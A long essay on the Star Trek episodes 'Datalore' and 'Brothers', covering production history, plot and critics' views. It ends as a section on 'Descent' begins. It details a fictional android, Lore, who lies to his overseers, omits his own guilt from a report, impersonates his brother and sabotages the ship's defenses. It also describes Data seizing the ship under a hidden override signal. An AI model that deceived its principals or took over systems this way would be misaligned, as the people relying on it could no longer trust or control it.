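# "Datalore" and Lore, the treacherous twin of Star Trek's Data

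## Data, Lore and the making of the episode

"Datalore" is a first-season episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an American science fiction series that ran from 1987 to 1994. It first aired on January 18, 1988. In the episode, a starship's crew finds and reassembles Lore, an android who looks exactly like their colleague Data. Lore then tries to hand the crew over to the Crystalline Entity, a huge spaceborne creature that feeds on living things and can strip a planet of life. Brent Spiner plays both androids. The episode gave Data a family history, and the writers kept returning to it. *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch* (DeCandido, 2011) lists five later episodes and a film that build on it.

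### Data and his maker

The series takes place in the 24th century aboard the *Enterprise*, a ship of Starfleet, which explores and defends space for a federation of planets that includes Earth. Captain Jean-Luc Picard commands the ship, and William Riker is his first officer. Data ranks next as second officer and runs the ship's operations from the bridge. He calculates faster than any human, feels no emotion, and wants to be more human. "Datalore" opens with him practising a sneeze at a mirror. Gene Roddenberry, who created *Star Trek*, told Spiner that Data would become more and more like a human as the series went on, but never fully human.

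Until this episode, Data believed he was the only android of his kind. The crew of another starship, the *Tripoli*, had found him 26 years earlier on Omicron Theta, a farming and science colony from which every settler had vanished. His memory held the knowledge of the 411 colonists, though he did not know why. He went on to attend Starfleet Academy and became an officer. His shipmates accept him as one of them, though with some awkwardness. When the officers stumble over their words after discovering a second android, Picard tells them that humans are just another kind of machine.

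Recaps differ on how much Data knew about his maker. According to SlashFilm's *Data Had An Entirely Different Backstory Planned Before Star Trek's Datalore*, he knows from the start that a scientist, Noonien Soong, built him. In the act-by-act summary at Memory Alpha, an encyclopedia written by *Star Trek* fans, the crew pieces this together in a hidden laboratory on Omicron Theta, which follows the scenes more closely. Soong had been Earth's foremost robotics scientist until he promised a positronic brain, failed to deliver it and disappeared. He moved to the Omicron Theta colony under another name and kept working until he succeeded. Data and Lore are the two best-known Soong-type androids, the humanlike machines that came out of that work. Roddenberry named both Soong and Khan Noonien Singh, a villain of the original 1960s series, after Kim Noonien Singh, a friend of his in the Second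 World War.

The positronic brain comes from Isaac Asimov, who wrote his first robot stories in 1939 and 1940. Physicists had only recently discovered the positron, and the word made the device sound scientific, though Asimov never explained how it worked. The episode's dialogue credits Asimov in a line about Soong, who kept his reputation "until he tried to make Asimov's dream of a positronic brain come true" (quoted in Great Books Guy, 2023). Robert Justman, a producer, had proposed a spoken credit in a memo of October 28, 1986, exactly a year before filming began.

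Asimov's brains come with a safeguard. His story "Runaround" (1942) sets out the Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first or second.

In Asimov's fiction, engineers cannot ordinarily build a positronic brain without the Three Laws of Robotics, and most of the plots come from conflicts between the laws. *Star Trek* borrowed the positronic brain but did not make the laws a necessary part of it. Soong gave the same kind of brain to Data and Lore, and Lore led the Crystalline Entity to the colony where he was made.

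AI researchers call a machine aligned when its aims fit those of the people it affects. By that definition, Data is aligned and Lore is misaligned. The engineers who assemble Lore find the same parts in him as in Data, so the crew can't tell from his hardware that he is misaligned.

### From love interest to evil twin

The story began as a romance, with no twin. Memory Alpha, drawing on the book *Creating the Next Generation*, dates the first outline to July 22, 1987, and gives its title as "Apocalypse Anon". In it, the *Enterprise* is on a rescue mission, and Minuet, one of the officers who go down to the planet, falls in love with Riker. He is shocked to learn that she is an android.

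Larry Nemecek's *Star Trek: The Next Generation Companion*, a standard reference book on the series, describes the early android differently. In the passage quoted in SlashFilm's *Star Trek's Lore Was Originally A Female Android*, she is a love interest for Data and does not look like him. Her job is to go into dangerous situations and fix them, like Red Adair, the American famous for putting out oil well fires. Nemecek and the outline may describe successive drafts. Whichever man she was meant for, the writers reused the idea. Two episodes after "Datalore", in a script by the two men who share that episode's story credit, Riker falls for a simulated woman who is also named Minuet. In "The Offspring" (1990), Data builds a female android, whom he regards as his daughter.

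Data's own origin was changing too. In the production notes of early 1987, unseen aliens built him. The notes described these aliens as "Earth Asian", so the producers looked for an Asian actor. The aliens would have given Data memories of their doomed homeworld and a personality blended from their own. A later idea had Starfleet build him to serve as a ship's officer. Soong replaced both as Data's creator. SlashFilm argues that this was the best choice, because an android that Starfleet could manufacture at will would have no reason to feel alone. Much of the alien version survives in the finished episode. Data still carries the records of a dead community, but its members were human colonists, and their memories do not shape his character.

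According to Nemecek, producer Rick Berman was saying by the end of the season that no other episode had changed so much from its original concept.

It is uncertain who thought of the twin. Nemecek credits Spiner, and Memory Alpha and SlashFilm repeat this on Nemecek's authority, so they add no independent support. When StarTrek.com, the franchise's official site, asked Spiner for *Remembering "Datalore" 26 Years Later*, he said, "The idea wasn't mine." He remembered Lore as entirely Roddenberry's invention. He suggested that someone might have confused the story with one about how he talked Berman into letting him play Soong, a part the producers had in mind for the actor Keye Luke, but added that after 26 years he was not sure of anything. The interviewer also asked the episode's director, Rob Bowman, who did not know.

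Spiner's denial deserves some weight, since people seldom disown a good idea that others credit to them. But he admitted that his memory was poor, and the screen credits do little to support his version. They credit the story to Robert Lewin and Maurice Hurley, while Roddenberry shares only the script credit. The question remains open, because a series' creator can easily suggest an idea in a meeting without taking a credit for it.

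### Eight days of filming

Bowman had not expected to direct "Datalore". He wanted "The Big Goodbye", in which Picard gets trapped inside a simulated detective story. That episode later won a Peabody Award. The production swapped the two scripts shortly before filming, giving "The Big Goodbye" to Joseph Scanlan and "Datalore" to Bowman.

Bowman has explained the swap in two incompatible ways. In an interview with the series' official magazine, quoted by Memory Alpha, he said he had heard that "Datalore" was in bad shape and that nobody could get it ready in time. He later told StarTrek.com that "Datalore" was ready and "The Big Goodbye" was not. The first account fits the records better. "The Big Goodbye" has the production number 113 and "Datalore" 114, which suggests that "Datalore" was the script that was moved back. Its final draft is dated October 19, 1987, and a revised final draft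 followed on October 26, two days before filming began. Even in the later interview, Bowman called the "Datalore" script "a work in progress" and said it was too long.

He took the assignment as something of an insult. He recalled that it felt like second-tier material, and that he and Spiner made a pact to turn it into a great show anyway.

Filming ran from October 28 to November 6, a total of eight working days, one more than the crew would otherwise have had. SlashFilm, following Nemecek, says that the swap freed up the extra day. Bowman attributed it to the technical difficulty of the episode, above all its split screens, which combine two separately filmed performances by Spiner in one picture. For conversations between the brothers, the crew could also film Spiner over the shoulder of a double, then turn the camera around and have him play the other part. Spiner, a stunt double and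 two photo doubles all appeared on camera as Data or Lore. Wil Wheaton, who played the doctor's teenage son Wesley Crusher, wrote in a 2007 review for the site TV Squad that one stand-in moved like a break dancer doing the robot, that he irritated Spiner, and that the production never used him again.

Spiner said his difficulties were mostly technical, such as working out where the other "me" was supposed to be in the frame. Bowman was more interested in the faces. He asked Spiner, who was still shooting the previous episode, whether he had a "Lore face", and what he saw convinced him that the episode would work. For one close-up, Bowman wanted a hint of wickedness that the audience would catch but the other characters would miss. He found it in a few frames shot after he had called "Cut", while Spiner was still enjoying himself.

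The worst interruption was over contractions. The writers were still revising the script during the shoot, and to further distinguish the brothers, they wanted Lore to use contractions such as "can't" and "isn't" and Data to be unable to. Data had been using contractions since the series began. According to Wheaton's TV Squad review, written twenty years later, Spiner refused to shoot the scene until somebody made a final decision, and work stopped while Roddenberry, the producers and the writers met about it in the middle of the bridge set. The rule was adopted, and Lore explains it to Data in the finished episode, but Data breaks it in the closing scene by answering "I'm fine" when Picard asks whether he is all right.

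In *TNG Review*, a companion post on his website, Wheaton (2007) suggests how this could happen. He recalled that on several episodes of the first two seasons, the actors received new pages in the morning for a scene they would film that afternoon, then replacement pages after lunch. He had reread an original script of "Datalore" and thought it better than what reached the screen. He suspected that the episode had been caught in a fight among the producers, with Roddenberry wanting one particular thing to happen and the rest having to fit around it. Wheaton presented this as a guess and asked a writer from the show to confirm or deny it. The dates of the two October drafts at least show that the script was still changing days before filming.

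Roddenberry's contribution is hard to determine. He shares the script credit with Lewin. It was Roddenberry's last script credit on any *Star Trek* series, although he lived until October 1991. Bowman could not recall any input from him on the episode.

After the shoot, Bowman's crew had storyboards for the Crystalline Entity's pursuit of the ship by November 19. The creature was one of the show's first uses of computer graphics. Andrew Probert, an illustrator on the series, had drawn designs for it but found that the finished Entity looked nothing like them. The composer Ron Jones recorded the score on December 18, with a six-note theme for Lore and a three-note theme for the Entity.

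The broadcast a month later drew a Nielsen rating of 10.3, on the standard American measure of television audiences. "The Big Goodbye" had scored 11.5 the week before, and "Angel One" scored 11.4 the week after. Some accounts give the figure as 10.3 million viewers, but it is almost certainly a percentage of households with a television. *Star Trek Ratings History* (Fuller, 1999) puts the first season's average audience at about 8.55 million homes, and no episode that season has a rating below 8.9, so the ratings cannot be counts of homes in millions. A 10.3 was ordinary for the season, in which the premiere drew 15.7 and every later episode drew between 8.9 and 12.7.

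## "Datalore" (1988): how Lore deceives the crew

The *Enterprise* is passing near Omicron Theta on its way to another assignment, and Picard stops to find out what happened to the colony. Nothing lives there now, not even bacteria in the soil. Riker leads a landing party to the spot where the *Tripoli* found Data lying in the open. Geordi La Forge, the blind helm officer, sees through a sensor device worn over his eyes, which shows him that the rock wall beside them is artificial. He finds a hidden door to a passage that leads to Soong's laboratory.

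Children's drawings hang on the laboratory wall. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, each drawing shows a giant snowflake in the sky and horrified people trying to run from it. Data knows only that the pictures refer to something dangerous. La Forge finds, in a storage area, the parts of an android identical to Data, and the officers take them back to the ship.

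The chief engineer, Argyle, and the ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, put the android together. Data lets them open him up so they can compare his circuitry with the android's. Before they do, he shows Crusher the hidden off switch on his body and asks her to keep it secret.

### Lore's deception, step by step

Lore wakes while Picard is wondering aloud which android Soong built first. Lore falsely claims that Data came first and that Soong built Lore to replace his "imperfect" brother. The order matters because Lore was found in pieces, which could mean that a newer android was unfinished but suggests that an older one was deliberately dismantled.

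On the bridge, Lore pretends to know very little. La Forge and Wesley explain the helm controls to him. Then Riker recites the first part of the Pythagorean theorem, and Lore continues it without thinking but stops just before the last word, "sides", which he claims he never really knew. His face twitches, and he says he enjoys pleasing humans.

Lore behaves differently with Data. Data tells him that Riker tricked him into revealing how much he knew, and warns him not to underestimate humans. Data means well, but Lore now knows that his act has failed and that Riker saw through it. In Data's quarters, Lore mocks their maker as "Often Wrong Soong" and sneers at Data's efforts to imitate people. When Data asks again who came first, Lore admits that he did, and says the colonists envied him and persuaded Soong to build a less perfect android. He then offers to help Data become more human, which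 is what Data most wants.

Lore tells the crew that Data was a flawed first attempt, but privately tells Data that he was built second and deliberately made less capable. Lore is the superior model in both versions. The private version is more persuasive because it sounds like a confession, though it still leaves out the worst of what Lore did.

Data asks Lore to write a report for the captain on the colonists' fate. Lore reports that the Crystalline Entity killed the colonists and spared the two androids because they were not alive. He leaves out his own part in the attack. Picard and Riker study the report on the bridge. It correctly explains why the planet is dead but gives them no reason to fear Lore.

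Lore mixes a pill into a glass of champagne and offers it to Data, who drinks it and collapses. Lore then reveals that he learned to communicate with the Entity and led it to the colonists for revenge. He changes into Data's uniform, calls the Entity and tells it to know him as Data from now on.

Worf, an officer from the Klingon warrior people, detects the signal, and Wesley goes to investigate. Lore, pretending to be Data, says that Lore attacked him and had to be switched off. When his face twitches, he claims to be practising Lore's twitch, a clever excuse because Wesley recently walked in on the real Data practising a sneeze. Once Wesley has gone, Lore uses a small tool to remove his own twitch and give one to Data, so anyone relying on the twitch, the easiest way to tell the brothers apart, would now mistake Data for Lore.

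When the Entity reaches the ship, Picard wants to question Lore. Riker and Wesley go with Lore, who is posing as Data, to the quarters where the real Data is lying. Lore rapidly flips Data's off switch to make his body shake, then tells the other two to leave, saying he cannot control his brother. Riker returns to the bridge believing that he has left Data to deal with a dangerous Lore.

Lore follows and offers to talk to the Entity. He tells it that the humans aboard are powerful, and it backs away, so he appears to have helped. Then he proposes a show of force. The crew will use the transporter, which moves people and objects instantly from place to place, to put something like a tree into space, and then destroy it with phasers, the ship's energy weapons. To use the transporter, the crew would have to lower the ship's shields, which are all that keeps the Entity out. Picard agrees to the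 plan. Lore goes to a cargo bay and tells the Entity when to attack.

Wesley and Dr. Crusher revive Data, and the three confront Lore there. Lore takes the doctor's hand phaser, threatens to burn Wesley alive and orders her to leave. He shoots at her as she runs and sets her sleeve on fire, which gives Data a chance to knock the weapon away. Data fights Lore and throws him onto the transporter platform, and Wesley beams Lore into space. In his A.V. Club review, Zack Handlen (2010) credits Data with working the transporter, but in the fuller summaries, Wesley does.

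### The warning signs

Lore makes mistakes throughout, and crew members notice several of them. The table follows Memory Alpha's act-by-act summary, with details from two reviews.

| Warning sign | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Lore finishes the Pythagorean theorem after feigning ignorance | Riker and Data | Data tells Lore that Riker tricked him |
| Lore has lied about his knowledge, about who came first, and repeatedly since waking | Data | Data says he must report the lies, then leaves Lore alone in his quarters |
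| Lore leaves his room and heads for another deck | Tasha Yar, the security chief | Picard sends Data to check on him |
| "Data" has a facial twitch and uses contractions | Wesley | Wesley tells the officers, who rebuke him |
| "Data" says he switched his brother off, though Data wanted the switch kept secret | Dr. Crusher | She grows suspicious but takes no action until Wesley persuades her to visit Data's quarters |
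| "Data" calls the first officer "Riker", without his rank | Nobody remarks on it | Nothing |
| "Data" answers Picard's usual order, "Make it so", with "Sir?" | Picard, to judge by his face | Picard says "Do it", and later has Worf watch him |

Crusher's conclusion depended on a private conversation, so the others did not know that what "Data" had said was odd. Wesley's evidence was easier to share, and he shared it repeatedly. Picard told him to shut up, and so did his mother, who had been shocked to hear Picard say it. Picard then ordered them both off the bridge. On his way out, Wesley complained that the officers would have listened to an adult who said the same things.

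Earlier, Picard tries to deal with the risk by asking Data where his loyalties lie. Data assures him that he is completely loyal to Picard and Starfleet. Wheaton admired the scene, in which Data also asks Picard to stop calling Lore "it". Handlen found the scene fascinating but out of place, and doubted that Picard would give such a speech to an alien officer who had met others of his own kind. Yar later asks Picard whether Data can still be trusted, and Picard says he trusts him completely.

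Picard is right about Data, but Data's loyalty doesn't protect the crew from Lore. It becomes a danger once Lore can pass for Data, because the crew will trust whoever seems to be Data. Michelle Erica Green (2007), in *Datalore*, considered Yar's question the only really smart thing anyone does. She complained that nobody asks Lore about his purpose and that he apparently has free, unsupervised access to the ship's computer.

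### Does the plot need a foolish crew?

Most reviewers think Lore fools the crew too easily. DeCandido rated the episode four out of ten and called the crew "dumb as posts". In *talk about your dream of horses* (2009), which previews his book about the first season, Wheaton wrote that the characters are "credulous when they should be skeptical". He blamed lazy writing, in which things happen because the plot requires them. Handlen gave the episode a B- and thought Picard's irritation with Wesley was there only to drag out the tension, since Lore's scheme would have failed if Picard had listened. The M0vie Blog (2012) similarly complains that experienced officers behave almost incompetently so that a teenager can seem clever.

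Jamahl Epsicokhan was kinder in his 2006 review of the whole first season, giving "Datalore" three stars out of four, a score that only a few other episodes that season matched or beat. He accepted the main criticism, writing that the adults look "terminally clueless", but gave more weight to Data's history, the contest between the brothers, and Spiner, who he thought had created two distinct individuals. Jacob Licklider Reviews (2025) called "Datalore" the best episode of the series up to that point.

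Spiner's performance is the one thing nearly everybody likes. Green called his work as both androids lovely and subtle, and noticed that he gives Lore slightly freer movements and expressions. Even DeCandido, who found the body doubles embarrassing, enjoyed watching Spiner overact as Lore.

Some of the lapses that make the crew seem foolish are believable. People rarely ask a trusted colleague to prove who he is. Lore has Data's face, voice and uniform, and, as Handlen pointed out, he exploits the trust that Data has earned. Lore fools Riker in Data's quarters by staging the evidence. In an emergency, an officer could easily miss a dropped rank. Data's carelessness makes sense too, because he has just met the only other android of his kind. Green observed that Data accepts the word "brother" so simply that he never considers that a brother might abuse his trust.

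The officers are much harder to excuse for giving Lore so much freedom. Nobody knew why he had been in pieces, and almost nobody aboard could match his strength. *Star Trek The Next Generation*, a review at Doux Reviews, compares the scene at the helm with the original crew's treatment of Khan, another dangerous stranger who learned how their ship worked from his hosts. Riker had already caught Lore hiding what he knew. Picard had the staff to post a guard outside Lore's door, which would have been an ordinary precaution.

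The dismissal of Wesley is bad writing. By then everybody on the bridge knew that Data had an exact double and that the two had fought, and they had only the winner's word for which one he was. Picard could have asked "Data" about something that happened before Lore woke up, or kept him on the bridge while a security team revived the other android. It also makes no sense for the senior officers to ignore Wesley after one of them sent him to investigate. Memory Alpha's summary attributes that order to Riker, while Wheaton and The M0vie Blog attribute it to Picard.

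Wheaton particularly disliked this part. He thought it damaged both characters, because Picard gives Wesley an adult responsibility and then treats him as a child for carrying it out. *Datalore (TNG Rewatch, Season 1, Episode 12)* suggests that the opening scene links Data's wish to be human with Wesley's wish for adults to respect him. If the writers intended that parallel, they left Wesley's half unfinished. Wheaton expected Picard to apologize at the end, but Picard only asks whether Wesley can return to duty.

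Green considered a more generous reading, in which the officers snub Wesley on purpose so that Lore will not realize they suspect him. Picard's order to Worf gives this some support. But Worf is unprepared when he enters a lift with Lore, who beats him unconscious. If Picard did suspect an impostor, he sent Worf after an enormously strong android without a proper warning, and let that android leave to prepare a plan that depended on lowering the shields.

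The Crushers make another bad decision after they revive Data. They now have proof, and a call to the bridge could stop Lore's plan. Instead, the three of them go to the cargo bay without telling anyone. The doctor and her son might expect Picard to ignore them again, but Data has no such reason to keep quiet. The writers seem to have wanted the brothers to settle the matter themselves.

### What the episode leaves unexplained

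Lore's motive is never clear. He boasts of having "the full richness of human needs and ambitions" and speaks of the Entity's gratitude for the lives it consumed at the colony, but he does not say what he expects in return, and nobody in the episode asks him. Green wondered whether he wanted the starship, or wanted to impress Data with the power they could have together. A viewer on MetaFilter's FanFare forum suggested in 2020 that the Entity might kill the crew and leave the ship intact for Lore. This is a guess, but it fits the story well, because the Entity had left both androids unharmed on Omicron Theta.

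The attack on the colony is also hard to reconstruct. Lore says that he acted out of revenge, but the colonists had him taken apart, and he could not have called the Entity while he was in pieces. DeCandido's answer is that Lore lured it to the planet just before they dismantled him. The Entity apparently did not kill everyone at once, since children had time to draw it. Before the end, somebody also stored Lore's parts, copied the colonists' memories into Data and left him outside with a device that would react to visitors. The FanFare member who opened the discussion tried to put these events in order and concluded that the plot makes almost no sense, though he loved the episode. A delay between Lore's call and the final attack would solve most of the problem, but the script does not mention one.

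The ending contradicts Lore's plan. He has just told the Entity that it can attack when the crew uses the transporter, because the shields will be down. Wesley then uses the transporter to get rid of him, but the Entity leaves without attacking. Green called this a moment of "utter inconsistency", and viewers on FanFare noticed it too. The crew also does not try to follow the Entity, although it can kill a whole planet.

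Nobody tries to recover Lore either. Green was shocked that the crew would leave him in space, because she could not imagine them doing the same to a human villain. She was also disturbed by how little Data seems affected by the loss of his brother.

Data's closing "I'm fine" breaks the rule that he doesn't use contractions, so it could suggest that the wrong android was sent into space. Handlen complained that it "punishes you for paying attention". Some fans briefly believed that Lore had won. One FanFare member objected that the brothers would have needed time to change clothes again, and that Data would have had to believe for a moment that he was Lore. Data had also used contractions earlier in the episode, before anyone had found Lore, so the slip is weak evidence of a switch. It was most likely a mistake, and Lore's return in "Brothers", as a separate character from Data, rules out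 the switch.

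## "Brothers" (1990): why one android can be trusted and the other cannot

"Brothers" first aired on October 8, 1990, almost three years after "Datalore". It was the first script Rick Berman wrote for the series, and his first draft did not include Lore. In that draft, Data went to meet Noonien Soong, who had survived the end of the colony, while a second plot followed a sick child aboard the *Enterprise*. Michael Piller, who ran the writing staff, worried that once Data found Soong, they would only talk, so he suggested adding Lore to create some danger. Berman rejected the idea until Piller persuaded him, according to *Episode Behind the Scenes*, a page of production notes on the fan site TrekCore.

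Spiner played Data, Lore and Soong on alternate days, with four hours of makeup whenever he was Soong. Rob Bowman, directing his last *Star Trek* episode, recalled threatening to leave unless the studio let him film it his way. Lore returned to provide a threat, but Berman also gave him a grievance. The M0vie Blog's review, which quotes Bowman, prefers this Lore to the one in "Datalore", who was evil for the sake of being evil.

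### Soong calls his androids home

The ship is hurrying to a starbase with Willie Potts, a nine-year-old boy. A practical joke made him believe he had killed his older brother, and he ran into a forest and ate a fruit full of deadly parasites. On the way, Data stops talking mid-sentence and goes to the bridge. He cuts life support there, which drives everyone else out but does not harm him. He changes course, then imitates Picard's voice to lock the crew out of the computer with a very long code.

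The transporter chief, Miles O'Brien, disables the function that would let Data beam straight off the bridge. Data walks to a transporter room instead, behind a moving series of force fields that the security guards cannot get through. He beams down to a planet, where an old man returns him to normal. Data remembers nothing that happened after he stopped mid-sentence.

The old man is Soong, who has summoned Data with a homing signal. Soong is dying and has made an emotion chip to give Data feelings. The signal has also reached Lore, who drifted in space for about two years before a ship of Pakleds, a slow-spoken species of scavengers, picked him up. Soong thought Lore was still in pieces, so he never considered that both androids might come. He switches Lore back on over Data's objections.

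Lore is angry at being dragged there and is about to leave when Soong mentions that he is dying. Lore turns back, insists that Soong looks fine and asks whether this is a trick. *Brothers* (Green, 2008) describes Lore's distress as the most moving part of the story. Soong had taken Lore apart and gone on to build Data, and Lore now asks him, "Why didn't you just fix me?" Soong answers that he did what he had to do, and that he would have worked on Lore too had he known that anyone had reassembled him.

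Soong needs a nap before he can operate. While he sleeps, Lore switches Data off and puts on Data's uniform, as he did in "Datalore", and Soong installs the chip in Lore by mistake. Lore starts singing a comic ballad, "Abdul Abulbul Amir". Soong tries to explain that the chip wasn't made for Lore, but Lore doesn't care. "You owe me, old man," he says. "Not him. Me." He throws Soong into a wall and beams away.

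Recaps disagree about whether this kills Soong. BreezeWiki's *Lore*, a copy of Memory Alpha's article on the character, calls the wound mortal, and The Mary Sue, a pop culture site, writes that Lore killed him. But Doux Reviews points out that Soong does not die on screen. When Riker's landing party finds him injured, he refuses to leave the planet, and the crew goes without him. In "Inheritance", three years later, Data reports that Soong is dead. Soong was already dying before Lore injured him, so the injury may only have hastened his death.

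### Lore, Soong and Juliana Tainer explain

In "Datalore", Lore claims that the envious colonists wanted a less perfect android. According to Memory Alpha's summary, he presents himself as too human for them, with his command of language and humor. Lore is a poor witness, and he told this story to Data, whose help he wanted, but the colonists did want to be rid of him.

In "Brothers", Soong corrects the claim that the colonists envied Lore, saying they were afraid of him. According to TrekCore's *Episode Trivia*, he also says the two androids are "virtually identical" except for a little programming. Data concludes, "I am not less perfect than Lore." Soong says Lore went wrong because he could not handle the emotions Soong had given him. Soong then built Data without emotions and spent the years after the colony's destruction trying to make emotions work.

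Lore and Soong both think that Lore had more human feeling than Data, but Lore considers it his great advantage, while Soong considers it the part of Lore that he got wrong.

Soong knows the design better than anybody, and his account reflects badly on him, because it makes Lore's crimes partly his own failure. But he is hardly impartial. He insists that Lore only needs fine-tuning, and he wakes Lore without hearing Data out about what Lore has done. Soon afterwards, he cannot tell the two androids apart. DeCandido's *Star Trek* rewatch notes that he also says nothing about his wife, who escaped from Omicron Theta with him.

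That wife, Juliana Tainer, appears in "Inheritance", first shown on November 22, 1993. She had helped Soong build Lore, and she introduces herself to Data as, in effect, his mother. In the official summary, which TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis* reprints, she gives Data two different accounts of why they left him behind. She first says that the Crystalline Entity's attack forced her and Soong to flee without him. Later, when Data mentions that he hopes to have another child, she admits that she had opposed building him because of how Lore had turned out. They could have taken him with them, but she wanted to leave him switched off because she feared he would become evil too.

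Data asks whether she would have left a biological child. She says she loved Data as if she had given birth to him, but could not bear the thought of dismantling him as she had dismantled Lore.

Her second story is more believable because it makes her look worse. However, the human Juliana was mortally wounded in the attack, and Soong copied her memories into an android who believes she is human. The android's memories of Lore therefore all come from the copy Soong made. Nothing in the episode suggests that he altered them, and he had little reason to give her memories of opposing him.

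Juliana does not say what was wrong with Lore. But her fear shows that someone who knew how Soong made both androids could not tell whether Data would be safe. If she had been sure that emotion was the only problem with Lore, an android without emotions should not have frightened her.

"Inheritance" also establishes the delay between Lore's call and the Entity's attack that the plot of "Datalore" requires. Data had a childhood of sorts, which Soong erased before the Entity came. The series never explains why the Entity took so long to arrive.

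### Emotion, ethics or treatment

Emotion alone cannot be what makes a Soong-type android dangerous, because Juliana is a Soong-type android who has emotions and harms nobody. She loves Data, has married again, and is shaken to hear that Soong is dead. But her feelings came from a human being, whereas Soong had to design Lore's himself. He may have designed them badly, which is more or less what he says.

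Lore's behavior with the chip is weak evidence either way. Green thought the chip made Lore's unstable mind worse, and BreezeWiki gives the same interpretation. But Soong had designed the chip for Data, and Lore had already tricked two people to get it.

Lore may also have feelings but no conscience. Doux Reviews describes him as identical to Data except that he lacks the morality to keep himself in check, and SlashFilm's *The Life And Legacy Of Dr. Soong* describes him as getting rid of his ethical subroutines, the software that makes an android weigh right and wrong. Soong does not give that explanation in "Brothers".

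Emotion and ethics may be connected here. In BreezeWiki's version, Data's emotionless childhood gave him a better understanding of right and wrong, so Soong could trust him with feelings later. According to The Mary Sue, too, Soong decided that Data was ready. Lore, by contrast, had strong feelings before he had any judgment, which would explain why Soong got such different results from nearly the same parts. But DeCandido's more detailed recap of the scene mentions only Soong's long effort to get the emotions right, so the idea that Data had to mature first looks like an interpretation, if an appealing one.

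Data also may not be as unfeeling as the comparison requires. When he apologizes to Soong for being unable to grieve for him, Soong replies that Data will grieve in his own way.

Another explanation is how Soong treated Lore. Green blamed "failed parenting" for Lore's murderous impulses and observed that even at the end of his life, Soong cared more about giving Data emotions than about giving Lore's existence some meaning. The M0vie Blog found it easy to see how such a self-absorbed man might have created a sociopath by accident. Lore's complaint is fair, since Soong had put Lore's parts in storage, meaning to correct him eventually, and then left them behind when he fled.

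However, the dismantling does not explain how Lore became dangerous, because he had already frightened the colonists and called the Entity before Soong took him apart. Perhaps the colonists' fear drove him to it, but the series shows almost nothing of his early life. It does show that Soong and Juliana also treated Data badly, erasing his childhood memories and abandoning him, yet he did not turn out like Lore. But Data could not remember any of it, had no emotions with which to resent it, and soon found a home in Starfleet.

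Eruditorum Press's *"What Are We?": Inheritance* favors the idea that Data owes his creativity, curiosity and good manners to Juliana. That may be so, but she also helped make Lore, so her influence alone cannot explain the difference between the brothers.

The episodes don't allow a firm choice among these explanations, because the androids differed in both their emotions and their treatment. Lore had emotions, and the people around him feared him and had him dismantled, while Data had no emotions and was given a career. Their hardware also differs slightly. BreezeWiki lists a component called a phase discriminator, Type L in Lore and Type R in Data, though no one attributes their different behavior to it. Soong's account is still the best available, because only he can say what he changed between the two.

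### A command Data cannot refuse

Data gains more control of the *Enterprise* in a few minutes of "Brothers" than Lore does in all of "Datalore", even though all these explanations assume that Data is the safe one. He needs only his access, his speed and a good imitation of Picard's voice, whereas Lore needed Picard's consent before the crew would lower the shields.

While Soong's signal lasts, Data puts his maker ahead of everyone aboard. The signal overrides Picard's orders, Data's own judgment and the needs of Willie, a dying child. Asimov's first law would have stopped a robot from obeying it, at least if the robot knew about Willie. The signal also leaves Data unaware of what he is doing, so he cannot refuse or warn anyone. His ordinary aims have not changed. Once Soong has shown him how to recover the memory, he realizes he has put Willie in danger and gives the ship back to the crew.

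Soong never asks how Data got there. One commenter on DeCandido's recap defended Soong, saying he was only calling back something he had built and could not have known that Data would take over a starship. This defense is weak because, whatever Soong knew about Data's job, he used a signal that made no exception for the safety of anyone in the way. Green wondered what would have happened if Soong had sent it on the eve of Wolf 359, Starfleet's disastrous battle two episodes earlier with the Borg, a race of cyborgs.

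Data returns to duty as if nothing had happened. DeCandido thought it impossible that Starfleet would keep him as third in command, and his readers argued about it at length. A commenter called Lsana argued that an android with a person's rights also has a person's responsibilities, and wondered what other surprises might be in his programming. Others replied that Data was the victim, and that Starfleet does not dismiss human officers whose minds an alien has controlled. Both sides have a point, because Data can be blameless and still be a risk. Another commenter, Christopher L. Bennett, suggested that the risk had died with Soong, since nobody else knew how to control Data, at least until Lore worked it out in "Descent".

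In *Remembering "Datalore" 26 Years Later*, Bowman said that meeting Lore left Data asking, "Is there any of that in me?" Bowman saw them as opposites, with Data predictable and dependable and Lore narcissistic and unrestrained. He thought the discovery humbled Data, who might have flaws that had not yet surfaced, and that Data loved his brother despite everything. Little of this is visible in "Datalore" itself, but "Brothers" shows that Data does share at least one weakness with Lore, because the homing signal works the same way on both androids.

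### What Lore's crimes show about Data

In "Silicon Avatar", first shown on October 14, 1991, the Crystalline Entity attacks a new colony while Data, Riker and Dr. Crusher are there. Two colonists die, and the rest survive in caves. Starfleet sends Kila Marr, a scientist who has already made up her mind about Data. She has devoted her life to studying the Entity since it killed her teenage son on Omicron Theta. DeCandido's *Star Trek* rewatch points out that the dates do not quite work, because nobody was supposed to know what had destroyed that colony until "Datalore".

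Marr holds a grudge, but she also has a reason to suspect Data. Of eleven recorded attacks, this is the first with any survivors, and Data was among them. Since Lore had helped the Entity, she suspects that it spared the others because Data was helping it too. She threatens to have him disassembled if she finds proof. Data suggests instead that two minerals in the rock, kelbonite and fistrium, shielded the caves.

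The history of Omicron Theta counts against Marr's theory. Both androids were there, and Lore was in league with the Entity, but their presence did not protect the colonists. If Data had been following his brother's example, Marr should not have expected survivors.

How much Lore's betrayal should count against Data depends on whether the fault lies in something they share. Juliana had good reason to worry, since she had to decide before anyone had seen how Data would behave out in the world. Marr meets Data some thirty years later, when he has already had a long career in Starfleet. That career is strong evidence about what Data wants, and it ought to outweigh what Lore did. But it gave no hint of the homing signal, which nobody suspected until Soong used it. Lore would have been a better guide to that kind of hidden device, because an engineer who had found one in him would have had good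 reason to look for another in Data.

Marr changes her mind about Data without weighing the evidence. She apologizes to him and asks whether he carries her son's memories. He does, and at her request he speaks the boy's words in the boy's voice. DeCandido found her hostility extreme and her sudden affection unconvincing. That affection also has little to do with whether Data is loyal.

Picard wants to communicate with the Entity before considering force, so Marr and Data devise a signal of graviton pulses, and the creature responds. Marr then switches to a continuous beam and locks the controls so that nobody can stop it, much as Data had locked the crew out in "Brothers". The beam shatters the Entity. Marr tells Data she did it for her son. Data answers that her son was proud of her work as a scientist and would not have wanted this.

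## "Descent" (1993) and after: Lore corrupts Data and returns

Lore poses as Data to get what he wants in "Datalore" and "Brothers", but in "Descent" he corrupts Data. The two-part story closed the show's sixth season on June 21, 1993, and opened the seventh on September 20.

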